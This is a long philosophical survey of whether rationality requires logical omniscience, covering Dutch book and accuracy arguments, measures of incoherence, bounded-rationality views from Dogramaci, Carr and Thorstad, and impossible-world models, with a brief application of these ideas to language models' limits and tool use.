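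So the contrast between moving and believing cannot excuse the agent. Dogramaci can still excuse it on other grounds. The agent ought to be interested in the answer, so it can't dismiss the answer as clutter, but his rule applies only if the answer is also a simple or recognised consequence of what the agent knows, and here it is neither. With only three shops, there would be six possible orders, and both Dogramaci and Christensen would fault an agent that missed the answer. With forty shops they disagree because the problem is difficult, not because the agent is free to form no belief.

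Dogramaci has a broader complaint about the word "ideal". It can describe a theory that ignores some real constraint, as a physics problem ignores friction. Ignoring the constraint may make the theory simpler, but it gives us no reason to accept the theory's odd results as true. "Ideal" can also describe a person who never breaks any rule of rationality. In Dogramaci's view, such a person might still be slow and forgetful, because "Calculate faster!" is not a rule of rationality. Similarly, he says, there may be a fastest possible dancer, but nobody ought to dance like that. He says he has no argument for this claim and is appealing to our understanding of the concept.

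In chess, calculating further is part of playing better, since the aim of the game is fixed. The two sides disagree about whether it is also part of reasoning better. Christensen could reply that Kelly also failed to calculate, and that the calculation she needed was merely very short.

### Sure loss and accuracy

The arguments so far rely heavily on intuitions about cases. Two other arguments are more formal and are meant to show that incoherent credences are bad for the person who has them, either because they make her lose money or because they take her further from the truth.

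In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument from sure loss, also called the Dutch book argument, links a person's credences to the bets that those credences make acceptable. A unit bet pays 1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with credence 0.6 in the claim should regard 0.6 as a fair price, whether buying or selling. If her credences violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets, each at a price she considers fair, will together lose her money whatever happens. The conclusion is that her credences ought to obey the axioms. Some versions assume that she will accept the bets, but others assume only that her credences make them acceptable.

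The accuracy argument, which James Joyce put forward in 1998, uses a measure of how far credences are from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A common measure is squared error, by which a credence of 0.6 in a true claim has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. For suitable measures, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case.

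Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. If she can bet on either outcome, she considers 0.6 a fair price for each bet, which pays 1 if it wins, so she pays 1.2 for both. Exactly one bet will win, so she loses 0.2 whether or not it rains.

| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Payout from the two bets | 1 | 1 |
| Result after paying 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
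| Squared error of credences 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| Squared error of credences 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

She loses 0.2 whether or not it rains, and a confidence of 0.5 in each claim would have been more accurate in either case. She can work this out without knowing anything about the weather.

Now suppose that she has credence 0.7 in T, an unproved theorem of logic, and 0.3 in not-T. These add up to 1, but since T is true in every possible case, someone can make her lose for certain by buying a unit bet on T from her for 0.7. She will have to pay out 1, which leaves her 0.3 worse off. Her credences also have a squared error of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, while credences of 1 in T and 0 in not-T would have none. Both arguments therefore imply that she is irrational, as they do in the rain example.

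The difference is in what anyone would need to know to exploit her mistake or correct it. In the rain example, an opponent only has to add 0.6 and 0.6. In the case of the theorem, an opponent has to know which side to take. If T were a logical falsehood, buying the bet on T for 0.7 would simply lose the 0.7. The opponent needs a proof, and a person who had the proof herself would not have stayed at 0.7. (Whether it matters that no opponent with realistic computing power could find the winning bets is a further question.)

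She can't use the accuracy argument to improve her credence in T either. She knows that 0 or 1 would be more accurate than 0.7, but she doesn't know which. Judged by her own credence, the expected squared error for T is

- 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she stays at 0.7;
- 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 if she moves to 1;
- 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 if she moves to 0.

So by her own lights she should stay where she is.

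Even under a stricter definition of sure loss, missing a proof can make a person incoherent. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes that a person is incoherent exactly when she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under any interpretation of the claims involved. The claim that a remote digit of pi is 1 is false under some interpretations, for example if "pi" named a different number, so a credence of 1/2 in that claim alone is not incoherent. But suppose she is also certain of some axioms that entail the claim, and has missed the proof. She would pay 1 for a unit bet on the axioms and sell a unit bet on the digit for 1/2. If the axioms are true under an interpretation, so is the claim about the digit, and the two payouts cancel. If the axioms are false, she gets nothing from the first bet and may have to pay out on the second. She loses at least 1/2 either way.

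Dogramaci objects to the accuracy argument because a rational attitude is not the same as an accurate one, or even a provably accurate one. If you know of no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, being certain of it isn't rational, even though your certainty would be perfectly accurate. Andrew Wiles's first public proof contained an error, so some doubt was reasonable even for people who had heard that there was a proof. Dogramaci expects defenders of the argument to reply that they mean ideal rationality, which leads back to the dispute over what "ideal" means.

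Dogramaci's objection is convincing for remote theorems, where the agent has no way to find the available improvement in accuracy. It is much less convincing for the rain example, where she has everything she needs to see that 0.5 and 0.5 would be better. His own theory also rules out the credences of 0.6, because one of its rules is that if you are considering some claims and can know that exactly one of them is true, your credences in them should add up to 1.

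### Ranking agents that all fall short

If every real agent is incoherent, a standard that only separates the coherent from the incoherent puts them all in one group. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, argues that an unattainable ideal can still matter, as long as we can make sense of better and worse approximations to it. He compares it to an engineering drawing of a perfect cylinder. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but we can still use the drawing to judge which of two real parts is better. Zynda develops a way to order incoherent credences from less to more coherent.

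Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares three approaches to measuring how incoherent someone's credences are: looking for coherent subsets of them, working out her sure loss relative to the size of the bets, and finding how far her credences are from the nearest coherent ones. The loss has to be scaled to the bets because raising the stakes would otherwise multiply it.

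The table below shows two of these measures for three pairs of credences. The squared distance is the sum of the squared changes needed to turn each pair into the nearest coherent one.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Sure loss on unit bets | Squared distance from coherence | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
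| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1.45 |

The person with 0.9 in both claims is worse off than the person with 0.6 in both, whether or not A is true. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel generalised this in 2017. If someone moves her credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, she becomes more accurate in every possible case, even if she stops before reaching them. For example, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55 cuts the squared error from 0.52 to 0.505 and the sure loss from 0.2 to 0.1. In her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel makes the broader claim that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

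The bottom row shows why that claim needs the word "generally". Credences of 0.9 and 0.2 are closer to coherence than 0.6 and 0.6, but they are far less accurate if A is false. A person who moved to them from 0.6 and 0.6 with no new evidence would become more coherent by growing much more confident in A for no good reason. Coherence measures how well credences fit together, so we can't judge from coherence alone whether someone had good grounds for them.

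For logical truths, a person's distance from coherence depends directly on luck. Smithies imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 claims whose negations are theorems, all so complicated that he can only guess which are which. A sensible person gives each claim a credence of 0.5, for a total squared error of 100 × 0.25 = 25. Someone who guesses, giving 0.9 to the claims she picks as theorems and 0.1 to the others, has a total error of 100 × 0.01 = 1 if all her guesses are right and 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 = 41 if half are wrong. The coherent credences are 1 for each theorem and 0 for each other claim, so these totals also measure distance from coherence. The lucky guesser is therefore much closer to coherence than the sensible person, though she reasoned worse.

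Smithies concludes that we should rank people by how close their reasoning is to ideal reasoning, not by how close their credences are to the ideal ones. On his account, good reasoning about logic means forming beliefs in a way that reliably tracks the logical facts. This suggests testing an agent on many problems to see how reliably it tells truths from falsehoods, so that one lucky guess would count for very little. The logically omniscient agent's beliefs would serve as the correct answers, which is useful whether or not anyone ought to be like that agent.

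Luck can also affect how close agents are to coherence after they learn. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic imagines two people, A and B, with incoherent credences about the bias of a coin. A starts out closer to coherence than B. They toss the coin and both update their credences by an adapted form of Bayes' rule. If the coin lands heads, A remains closer to coherence, but if it lands tails, B becomes closer. Both responded to the same evidence with the same diligence, so Babic thinks that which of them we judge more rational should not depend on the toss. Coherent agents don't have this problem, because they stay coherent after updating by Bayes' rule.

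Babic's result depends on how incoherent agents should update, which is an open question. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the usual updating rule is not defined for incoherent starting credences. They extend one of the main sure-loss arguments for the rule to find a property that a good updating plan should have whatever the agent's starting credences. A different updating method might avoid the reversal that Babic describes, but his example still shows that a ranking of two agents at one moment may change with the next piece of evidence.

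### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

For an imperfect agent, copying one part of what an ideal agent would do can be worse than not trying. Economists call this the problem of the second best. In Christensen's example, he has proved a fairly complex theorem, checked the proof several times, and is considering whether to bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If it is correct, an ideal agent would be certain of the theorem and take the free nickel. But Christensen knows that he sometimes makes mistakes. If his house is worth $400,000, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of an error is below about 1 in 8 million, and no sensible person is that confident in her own checking.

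Smithies takes a similar example from the philosopher Gary Watson. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally, he would shake his opponent's hand and thank him for the game. But he is so angry that he may hit his opponent with his racquet if he goes near him, so he should leave the court at once. Leaving resembles ideal behaviour less than offering his hand would, but it is the better choice for him.

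The same thing happens in chess. Suppose a sacrifice wins by force, but only if the player then finds ten difficult moves, while a quiet alternative leads to an easy draw. Optimal play requires the sacrifice. Suppose a weaker player makes it because a grandmaster would, then goes wrong a few moves later. She loses a game she could have drawn, even though her first moves were optimal.

Smithies tries to keep the ideal as the source of the ranking. He proposes ranking all the options by the ideal standard, crossing out those that the agent can't take on the basis of good enough reasoning, and choosing the best of the rest. That removes the bet on the house, the handshake and the sacrifice. But the result now depends mostly on which options are crossed out, and the ideal ranking doesn't help decide that. The ideal ranking can also treat options as equal when the difference between them matters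 a great deal to a real agent. Two chess moves may both lead to a draw with perfect play, though one is easy to follow up and the other nearly impossible.

For Smithies, which human limitations count depends on the context, so the same bet can be reasonable by one standard and unreasonable by another. Many defenders of coherence take a similar view, treating "rational" like "tall", which we apply differently to toddlers and basketball players. In *Real and Ideal Rationality*, Siscoe argues that no version of this view fits our everyday judgments about who is rational, and that those who want to keep coherence as a requirement must find another way to connect the ideal with real people.

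## The view that rational requirements depend on an agent's limits

Nobody can be certain of every logical truth. Many philosophers infer that rationality doesn't require such certainty, because what it requires of an agent depends partly on the agent's limits. Under their bounded standard, missing a consequence that the agent couldn't have worked out is a limit, not a defect. The idea comes from the ethical principle that "ought implies can". For example, someone who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child.

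### From "cannot" to "need not"

Smithies sets out the argument in five steps in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, although he goes on to reject it:

1. If rationality requires logical omniscience, I ought to be logically omniscient.
2. If I ought to be logically omniscient, I can be.
3. So if rationality requires logical omniscience, I can be logically omniscient.
4. I can't be logically omniscient.
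5. So rationality does not require logical omniscience.

Step 3 follows from 1 and 2, and step 5 from 3 and 4, so an opponent has to reject 1, 2 or 4. Smithies accepts step 4. There are infinitely many logical truths, and some are too complex for any finite thinker to grasp. Limiting the requirement to claims the thinker understands doesn't help, because people can understand a claim and still be unable to find out whether it is true.

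Smithies replies that rationality does sometimes require what a person can't do. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife, and people with Cotard delusion believe that they are dead. They can't shed these beliefs, but the beliefs are still irrational. An opponent might answer that most people can avoid such beliefs. Smithies then asks why a requirement can apply to one person who can't meet it but not to a whole species that can't.

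The delusions show that inability doesn't always excuse, but it may still excuse in some cases. A woman who has forgotten a phone number can't now believe that it ends in 7, and few people would call her irrational for that. So we still need to know whether failing to find a thousand-page proof is more like having a delusion or forgetting a number.

Jennifer Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, considers somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one of one's limbs belongs to someone else. She points out that the patient can, in a sense, believe the truth, because he has the concepts he needs to think "this is my limb". A defender of "ought implies can" could therefore keep the principle and weaken the "can" so that a brain injury doesn't count as an inability. The principle would then no longer excuse the delusion, but it wouldn't clearly excuse the person who lacks a proof either. That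 person has the axioms and rules of inference she needs, and lacks only a way to combine them in the time she has.

Nobody blames a patient for a delusion, and Smithies thinks the argument relies on two senses of "ought". In a thin sense, any standard creates obligations for whoever falls under it. The philosopher Richard Feldman gives the examples of a chef, who ought to make delicious food, and a juggler, who ought to keep the balls in the air, even if they can't. In a thick sense, people have only the obligations that we can fairly hold them responsible for meeting. Smithies holds that no single sense makes both steps true, because step 2 is false in the thin sense and step 1 is false in the thick sense.

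This preserves the ideal standard, but Smithies also concedes much of his opponents' position by agreeing that nobody has a thick obligation to be logically omniscient. His opponents still have to explain which conclusions a limited agent must draw.

### Rules that apply only to what the agent can know

Suppose Nora accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic and wonders whether every whole number is the sum of four squares, counting 0 as a square. The claim holds for 7 (4 + 1 + 1 + 1), for 23 (9 + 9 + 4 + 1) and for the two hundred other numbers she has tried. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that it always holds, but Nora has never heard of his proof and hasn't found one herself. Her credence in the theorem is 0.9. Under the ideal standard it should be 1, because the theorem follows from axioms she accepts.

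In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a more lenient rule, which Dogramaci reports and develops. Hacking kept the axioms of probability but made two of them depend on what the agent knows. An agent must be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it is one, and must add her credences in two claims only if she knows they exclude each other. The logical truth in Nora's case is "if the axioms hold, every whole number is the sum of four squares". She doesn't know this is a logical truth, so her credence may stay at 0.9.

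Nora would still violate Hacking's rule if she made a simpler mistake, such as giving credence 0.9 to the theorem and 0.3 to its negation. She knows that exactly one of them is true, so her credences in them should add up to 1, but these add up to 1.2. She can see this without a proof of either claim.

This requirement has a loophole, though, because people don't know what they don't believe. A stubborn reader could follow every line of Lagrange's proof, refuse to believe the result and so escape the requirement. Dogramaci therefore replaces "knows" with "is in a position to know". He doesn't analyse that phrase, but he assumes that nobody is in a position to know a remote theorem without a proof, whereas Kelly, who has overlooked the danger from the bear cub, is in a position to know that she is in danger.

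Robbie Williams suggests basing the requirement on what might be true from the agent's own point of view, rather than on what she knows. She then has to be certain only of what, for her, must be true. He wanted to make room for philosophers who doubt a law of logic because of paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Dogramaci objects that nobody could ever break Williams's rule. A student who is certain that he is thinking, but not that he exists, can say that for him it might be that he doesn't exist, which means he complies. Williams replied that the logic a person accepts might restrict what is possible for her. But if Nora accepts classical logic, this restriction rules out every possibility in which the axioms hold and the theorem fails, so she would still have to be certain of the theorem. Williams doesn't claim to have solved the problem for remote theorems.

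### Clutter and interest

Two principles from Gilbert Harman explain why people may ignore most of what follows from their beliefs. One is to avoid cluttering the mind with trivia, and the other is the condition about interest that Dogramaci used in judging Kelly. Harman stated this condition for consequences that a person recognises, and Dogramaci extends it to simple consequences that the person hasn't yet recognised.

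Nora is interested in the theorem, so it isn't clutter for her. She still doesn't have to believe it, because it is neither a simple consequence of what she knows nor one that she recognises. Her brother, who has no interest in numbers, doesn't have to believe it either. If they both had a copy of Lagrange's proof, only Nora would have to take it into account. But if her brother worked on software that relied on the theorem to give correct results, he ought to be interested in it, even if it bored him.

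Dogramaci combines Harman's condition about interest with Hacking's condition about knowledge. His norms apply only to claims that an agent has considered or ought to have considered. With that restriction, they are:

- if you can know a claim, your credence in it should be 1;
- if you can know that two claims are not both true, your credence that one or the other is true should be the sum of your credences in each;
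- if you can know that A is not true while B is false, your credence in B should be at least as high as your credence in A;
- if you can know that exactly one of several claims is true, your credences in them should add up to 1.

None of these mentions logic. A detective knows that either the butler or the maid, but not both, committed the murder. The detective's credences that the butler did it and that the maid did it should add up to 1, although logic doesn't rule out a third culprit.

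Each norm describes how credences should fit together at one time. Dogramaci pairs it with a norm about reasoning, which requires the agent to revise her credences on the basis of what she is in a position to know. He thinks the norms about reasoning are more basic. A person could arrive at credences that fit together through a bizarre train of thought, and we would still want to say that she had reasoned badly. So when Nora reads and follows the proof, she has to move her credence to 1, and to do so on the basis of the proof.

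But until then, she gets very little guidance. Dogramaci's norms give conditions under which a credence is compulsory, and he admits that he has trouble stating conditions under which one is forbidden. A credence of 0.01 in the theorem and 0.99 in its negation would satisfy the norms just as well as a credence of 0.9 in the theorem, even though two hundred successes and no failures are surely some evidence for it. Someone who wants to know how confident to be in an unproved theorem needs a further theory.

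The norm that requires credence 1 in whatever one can know also shares a difficulty with the ideal standard. Christensen has proved a theorem and checked the proof several times, so he presumably knows that it is true. His credence should then be 1, and he should be happy to bet his house against a nickel that the theorem is true. Dogramaci is comfortable with credence 1 in ordinary knowledge, such as that he has hands. Dogramaci could say that Christensen no longer knows the theorem is true once the stakes are that high, but then what people are in a position to know would depend on the bets they are offered.

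### The inferences a believer has to make

Cherniak asks how many inferences Nora has to make to count as believing the axioms at all. He starts from how we use beliefs to predict behaviour. Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". His opponent runs to save the photograph and shows him where it is. Holmes can predict this because he assumes his opponent will draw a few obvious conclusions from the smoke.

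Cherniak argues that having beliefs requires what he calls minimal rationality. Someone with a given set of beliefs and desires would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to her. If no inferences were required, knowing what people believe would never help us predict what they do, and if every useful inference were required, no human being would have beliefs. She must also avoid making too many bad inferences, because whatever beliefs we attributed to a creature that behaved at random, it would eventually do something that fit them.

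Nora easily meets this condition. Cherniak's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Some people have wanted all their lives to know whether it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and nobody takes their failure to find out as a sign that they don't accept the axioms. But if Nora couldn't work out that 3 comes after 2, we might doubt that she accepts them.

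Cherniak's norm requires a rational person to make all sound, feasible and useful inferences, which is stricter than the minimal condition for counting as a believer. Nora could satisfy the minimal condition and still violate this norm if a proof were feasible for her. A good number theorist might find one in a few weeks, but Nora has only the weekend. Whether a proof is feasible for her depends on which of these facts we take as given.

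The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already raised a similar worry, asking how anyone could choose a standard of rationality below perfection without being arbitrary. Cherniak answers that the particular subject's psychology determines the standard, especially how hard she finds various inferences and which beliefs she recalls together. He accepts that this makes minimal rationality sensitive to context.

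### One ranking with different limits held fixed

Carr uses the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "ought" to explain how an ideal "ought" and a bounded "ought" can both be correct. On this account, every use of the word depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and a set of circumstances that the speaker holds fixed. A person ought to do something if she does it in all the best possibilities that those circumstances leave open.

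In Carr's example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock, when they are due. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she also ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims are true, although they seem to require incompatible actions. Both depend on ranking possibilities by the library's rules, but the second holds fixed that she will be late. Holding more fixed generally lowers the standard, because it rules out the best possibilities.

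Carr treats rationality in the same way. People ought never to forget any of their evidence, but if they do forget some, their credences ought to fit what they remember. The ideal standard is the special case in which none of the agent's cognitive limits is held fixed. By that standard, Nora ought to be certain of the four-square theorem. If we hold fixed that she has no proof, her credence ought to fit the cases she has tried. If we also hold fixed that she has forgotten half of those cases, her credence ought to fit the other half. "Ought" implies "can" in each case, but what Nora can do depends on which limits are held fixed.

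Carr writes about people, but her account also applies to AI systems, whose limits are easier to separate. A language model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to any input. Its inference budget is the amount of computation it may use on an answer, and its tools are the other programs it may call. Suppose a user asks a model whether a 40-digit number is prime, and the number's last digit and the sum of its digits show that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

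| Held fixed | What the system ought to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Be certain of the right answer at once |
| Its weights | Find the answer by any means, such as pages of written arithmetic that it checks and repeats |
| Its weights and a budget of 200 words | Call a program that tests for primes, since a short request is enough |
| Its weights, the same budget, and a lack of tools | Say that it doesn't know, and put the chance at about 4 per cent |

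The 4 per cent comes from how common primes are. About 1 in 90 numbers of this size is prime, or about 1 in 24 of those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

All four verdicts can be true together. The top row supports a user's complaint that the system didn't know the answer, while the bottom row supports a developer's reply that it had no tools. That reply would be false if the system had a tool for testing primes and answered "yes, it is prime" without using it.

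An agent's limits would excuse far too much if they included everything that determines its output. With its weights and input fixed and no random choices, a language model has only one possible output. If we hold all of that fixed, we have to accept that a confident wrong answer was the best the model could do. To criticise the answer at all, we have to say that the model could have done otherwise in some respect that its weights determine, such as whether it calls the tool. We then need a reason not to say the same about whether it gets the arithmetic right without the tool.

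### Carr's charge against bounded standards

Carr thinks this question has no principled answer for people either. We usually expect less of someone because her memory, processing speed and computing power are limited, but not because she has biases or delusions or overestimates her driving ability. All of these are cognitive limitations, so we should have some reason for treating them differently.

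We excuse bad memory but not biases, and how common a limitation is doesn't seem to explain the difference, because many biases are just as widespread as bad memory. Whether people can improve doesn't seem to explain it either, because they can improve their memory with mnemonics and their deductive skill with exercises. We expect everyone to infer "A" from "A and B" and nobody to infer the four-square theorem from the axioms, but many inferences are of intermediate difficulty, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. We also don't make allowances for individuals as we do in ethics. Jeff Bezos may have a duty to give away $123 billion, while the rest of us have no such duty because we can't, but we don't make a similar exception that permits a conspiracy theorist to believe in conspiracies.

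She concludes that either bounded standards are seriously context-sensitive, meaning that no choice of fixed limits is privileged, or convention settles the choice. She uses "convention" to mean a regularity that helps people coordinate, such as driving on the left, where a different regularity would have served equally well.

Carr also argues that the ranking is partly conventional, except at the very top. She builds on Dogramaci's earlier view that we call each other rational and irrational to get people to form beliefs in similar and reliable ways, so that we can trust what they tell us. One person might want to see 23 quokkas with black noses before becoming 80 per cent confident that all quokkas have them, while another is satisfied with 19. Neither threshold is better on grounds of truth alone, but the two people should agree on one if they want to rely on each other's word.

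Carr imagines a fictional Lagrange who infers the four-square theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, but most of us would still call it a lucky guess, as we would if Nora made it. On Carr's account, people can't check such leaps, so a community adopts a small set of simple rules and rejects the rest, including many that never fail. The choice of rules is partly arbitrary. Small sets also spread more easily, much as Pig Latin caught on and letter-by-letter ciphers didn't.

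Another explanation doesn't need a convention. We suspect that someone who makes such a leap would have leapt just as readily to a false claim, as Smithies says of the man who believes a theorem by guessing. If the fictional Lagrange had made a thousand such leaps and reached a theorem every time, many people would stop calling it luck, even though they still couldn't check any of them.

Carr still sees value in bounded standards, and she thinks we need psychology, and some sociology, to work out what they are. But she claims that only the ideal standard is free of both convention and arbitrary context, and that philosophers who want to know what rationality fundamentally is therefore have to study it.

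### Thorstad's defence

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, answers both charges. He grants that Dogramaci's picture leads to conventions but denies that bounded rationality requires that picture. A theory could instead say that people should reason in whatever way makes their beliefs most accurate, given their limits, or in whatever way does the most good, and neither standard is a convention. Thorstad adds that leading theories of bounded rationality do make allowances for individuals. If you can think longer and harder than I can before forming a judgment, it may be rational for you to do so but not for me.

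This seems right about convention, though it doesn't remove the tie over the quokkas. Someone who cares only about accuracy still has no reason to prefer 19 to 23. But if she doesn't need to agree with others, she can call both permissible, which would make her standard tolerant rather than conventional.

Thorstad borrows a distinction from cognitive science to settle which limits to hold fixed. An agent's cognitive architecture consists of the features that stay constant over time and across different kinds of task. The capacity of working memory is part of the architecture, but its current contents are not. Thorstad proposes to hold fixed everything about the particular agent's architecture and nothing else about her inner workings. He argues that we can't change our architecture at the moment of choice, just as we can't grow a third arm to lift a weight.

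Thorstad's proposal sorts Carr's examples well. Limits on processing speed and computing power are architectural, so they reduce what rationality requires of an agent. Unreliable rules of thumb and overconfidence are not architectural, because the same architecture could run better methods and reach more modest conclusions. Limited memory capacity also reduces the requirements, but particular lapses, such as forgetting your partner's birthday, do not. Thorstad finds implicit bias harder to classify, partly because people disagree about what it is and whether it is irrational.

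Smithies' examples of delusion are a harder test. If a brain injury has permanently changed how a Capgras patient responds to faces, that may well be a fact about her particular architecture, and the proposal then seems to excuse her delusion. Thorstad says that our architecture allows us to reason without delusions. This is true of most people, but it seems false of the patients Smithies chose. Thorstad could answer that the injury only makes her husband's face feel strange, and that she could still reject the idea that he is an impostor. But then she can give up the delusion, so she is no longer an example of someone who is irrational for what she can't help.

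The proposal is also hard to apply to language models. Engineers use "architecture" for the design of the network before training. But by the definition from cognitive science, a trained model's weights also seem to belong to its architecture, since they stay the same from one task to the next. The weights store any bad habits the model picked up in training, so if we hold them fixed, we excuse a habit of confident guessing. If we instead hold only the design fixed, we fault the model for lacking any skill that different training might have given it.

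Thorstad doesn't claim to have a perfectly sharp line. He notes that most philosophers accept a distinction between culpable and innocent ignorance without agreeing on where it falls, and he offers his proposal as a reason to think there may be a privileged answer. He also says he isn't arguing against the need for ideal epistemology. He leans toward the view that there is only one kind of rationality, which depends on our limits, but he leaves open the possibility that ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible kinds of assessment.

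### Judging the process instead of the belief

Thorstad follows the economist Herbert Simon in shifting attention from beliefs to the processes that produce them. If someone gets new evidence, how soon must she change her mind? It is hard to say without first asking how she should think the evidence over and how long that takes. (Working out how long to think takes thought too, which threatens a regress.)

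People can make this shift in two ways. Simon took what Thorstad calls the indirect reading, on which a belief is rational if it results from a rational process. On the direct reading, we assess the process and the belief separately, so a rational process may produce a belief that is still open to criticism. Suppose Nora spends her weekend trying numbers and looking for a proof, then stops because she has to go to work. On the indirect reading, her credence of 0.9 is rational. On the direct reading, which Thorstad adopts in the paper, someone may still call it irrational, but saying only that would be misleading, because avoiding it would have meant wasting her time. Smithies could probably accept this second description.

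A process also has to be judged on more than one case, since any method can succeed once by luck. Trying small numbers and generalising worked for Nora on the four squares. If she had used it on the formula *n*² + *n* + 41, she would have found a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, but at 40 she would have got 1681, which is 41 × 41. Thorstad therefore asks in which environments a shortcut works, rather than whether it is rational in general.

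He developed these ideas in a 2024 book, *Inquiry Under Bounds*, where he argues that specifically epistemic norms apply to beliefs and not to inquiry. In his view, how someone ought to inquire depends on everything that matters in the situation, including the value of knowledge and understanding and any practical advantages and disadvantages. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens a discussion of the book by several philosophers. One of them, Alexandra Peláez, objects that an inquiry can go well or badly regardless of whether it was worth starting. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but the investigator can check her sources carefully or carelessly. Likewise, if Nora's tax return is due on Monday, she may be wrong to spend the weekend on squares and still search for a proof very skillfully.

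Thorstad replies that he can accept Peláez's claim that an inquiry may be good or bad as an inquiry, because this isn't a claim about whether anyone ought to carry it out or is rational to do so.

Another contributor, Z Quanbeck, argues that Thorstad's standard is too demanding for his purposes. Thorstad wants to show that much apparently biased thinking is rational for limited people, including anchoring, in which someone estimates a quantity by starting from a convenient number and adjusting it. But he also judges inquiry by how much good it does, which Quanbeck thinks makes apparently biased inquiry harder to defend. If rational inquiry has to be the best a person can manage, then anchoring is irrational whenever she could have used a slightly better method, and Nora's weekend was irrational if she could have spent it slightly better. Quanbeck suggests recognising several kinds of rational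 norm for inquiry, so that a person can satisfy one while falling short of another.

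## Separating easy consequences from remote ones

Under a bounded standard, an agent may miss remote consequences of its beliefs but not easy ones, so anyone who applies the standard has to tell them apart. Counting a consequence as easy whenever it takes a single step of reasoning would make the standard too demanding. A competent agent would have to believe everything that follows from its beliefs in one step, and an agent that fully met this requirement would be logically omniscient.

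### From one step to every step

Ines is about to play the game of taking one or two counters at a time, in which the last counter wins. There are twelve counters, and she may choose who starts. Write L3 for "with three counters left, the player to move loses against correct play", and likewise for other numbers. Ines has worked out L3. She has also noticed that a player can always answer the opponent's move so that the two moves together remove three counters. She therefore believes:

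- L3;
- if L3, then L6;
- if L6, then L9;
- if L9, then L12.

L12 follows from these beliefs by three applications of *modus ponens*, so Ines should let her opponent start. But she hasn't put the beliefs together, and she offers to go first. This is not unusual. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, remarks that many games would be pointless if players always used the winning strategies that follow from what they know.

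Now suppose that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs by one application of a rule. Take any derivation that starts from those beliefs. Each line is either a starting belief (counting the simple axioms of logic as starting beliefs) or follows from earlier lines by one application of a rule. An induction shows that the agent believes every line:

- Line 1 has no earlier lines to follow from, so it is a starting belief and the agent believes it.
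- Suppose the agent believes lines 1 to *k*. Line *k* + 1 is either a starting belief or one step away from lines that the agent believes. In both cases the agent believes it.

The agent therefore believes the last line of the derivation. In a complete proof system, every logical consequence of the starting beliefs is the last line of some derivation, so the agent believes them all. Bjerring and Skipper call this a "collapse result" in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*. Allowing five steps instead of one makes no difference, because whatever follows in one step also follows within five. Allowing no steps makes the requirement empty. Elga and Rayo's argument about chains of obvious entailments has the same structure.

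Dogramaci's condition about interest blocks many such chains, since nobody is interested in most lines of most derivations. It doesn't block this one, because Ines wants to know whether L12 is true and so has a reason to be interested in L6 and L9. By his rule, she ought to believe L6 because it is a simple consequence of what she knows. Once she believes L6, she also knows it, so she ought to believe L9, and then L12. Dogramaci could answer that each inference takes time and that his rule doesn't require her to have finished.

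### Worlds that are subtly impossible

Hintikka's original model can't represent Ines, because L12 holds in every possible world where her four beliefs hold. A popular repair, which Hintikka suggested in 1975, adds impossible worlds, where the laws of logic may fail. If one of Ines's open worlds is an impossible world where her four beliefs are true and L12 is false, she doesn't believe L12.

It is hard to add enough impossible worlds without adding too many. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring wants to model agents who never miss a one-step consequence of what they know but do miss longer ones. He calls a world blatantly impossible if a contradiction follows in at most one step from what is true there, and subtly impossible if it takes more steps. His agents rule out every blatantly impossible world but may leave subtly impossible ones open. David Lewis had written to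 the philosopher Graham Priest that he didn't understand this distinction, although the uses of impossible worlds seemed to need it.

Bjerring represents a world by the set of sentences true in it. He assumes that worlds are complete, meaning that for every sentence, either it or its negation is true there. He then proves that if a collection of complete worlds includes any impossible worlds, some of them are blatantly impossible; in fact, all of them are.

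This is because a complete world where Ines's four beliefs are true and L12 is false must also settle L6 and L9, and however it does so, a contradiction is one step away.

| L6 | L9 | How one step produces a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| false | true or false | L3 and "if L3, then L6" give L6 |
| true | false | L6 and "if L6, then L9" give L9 |
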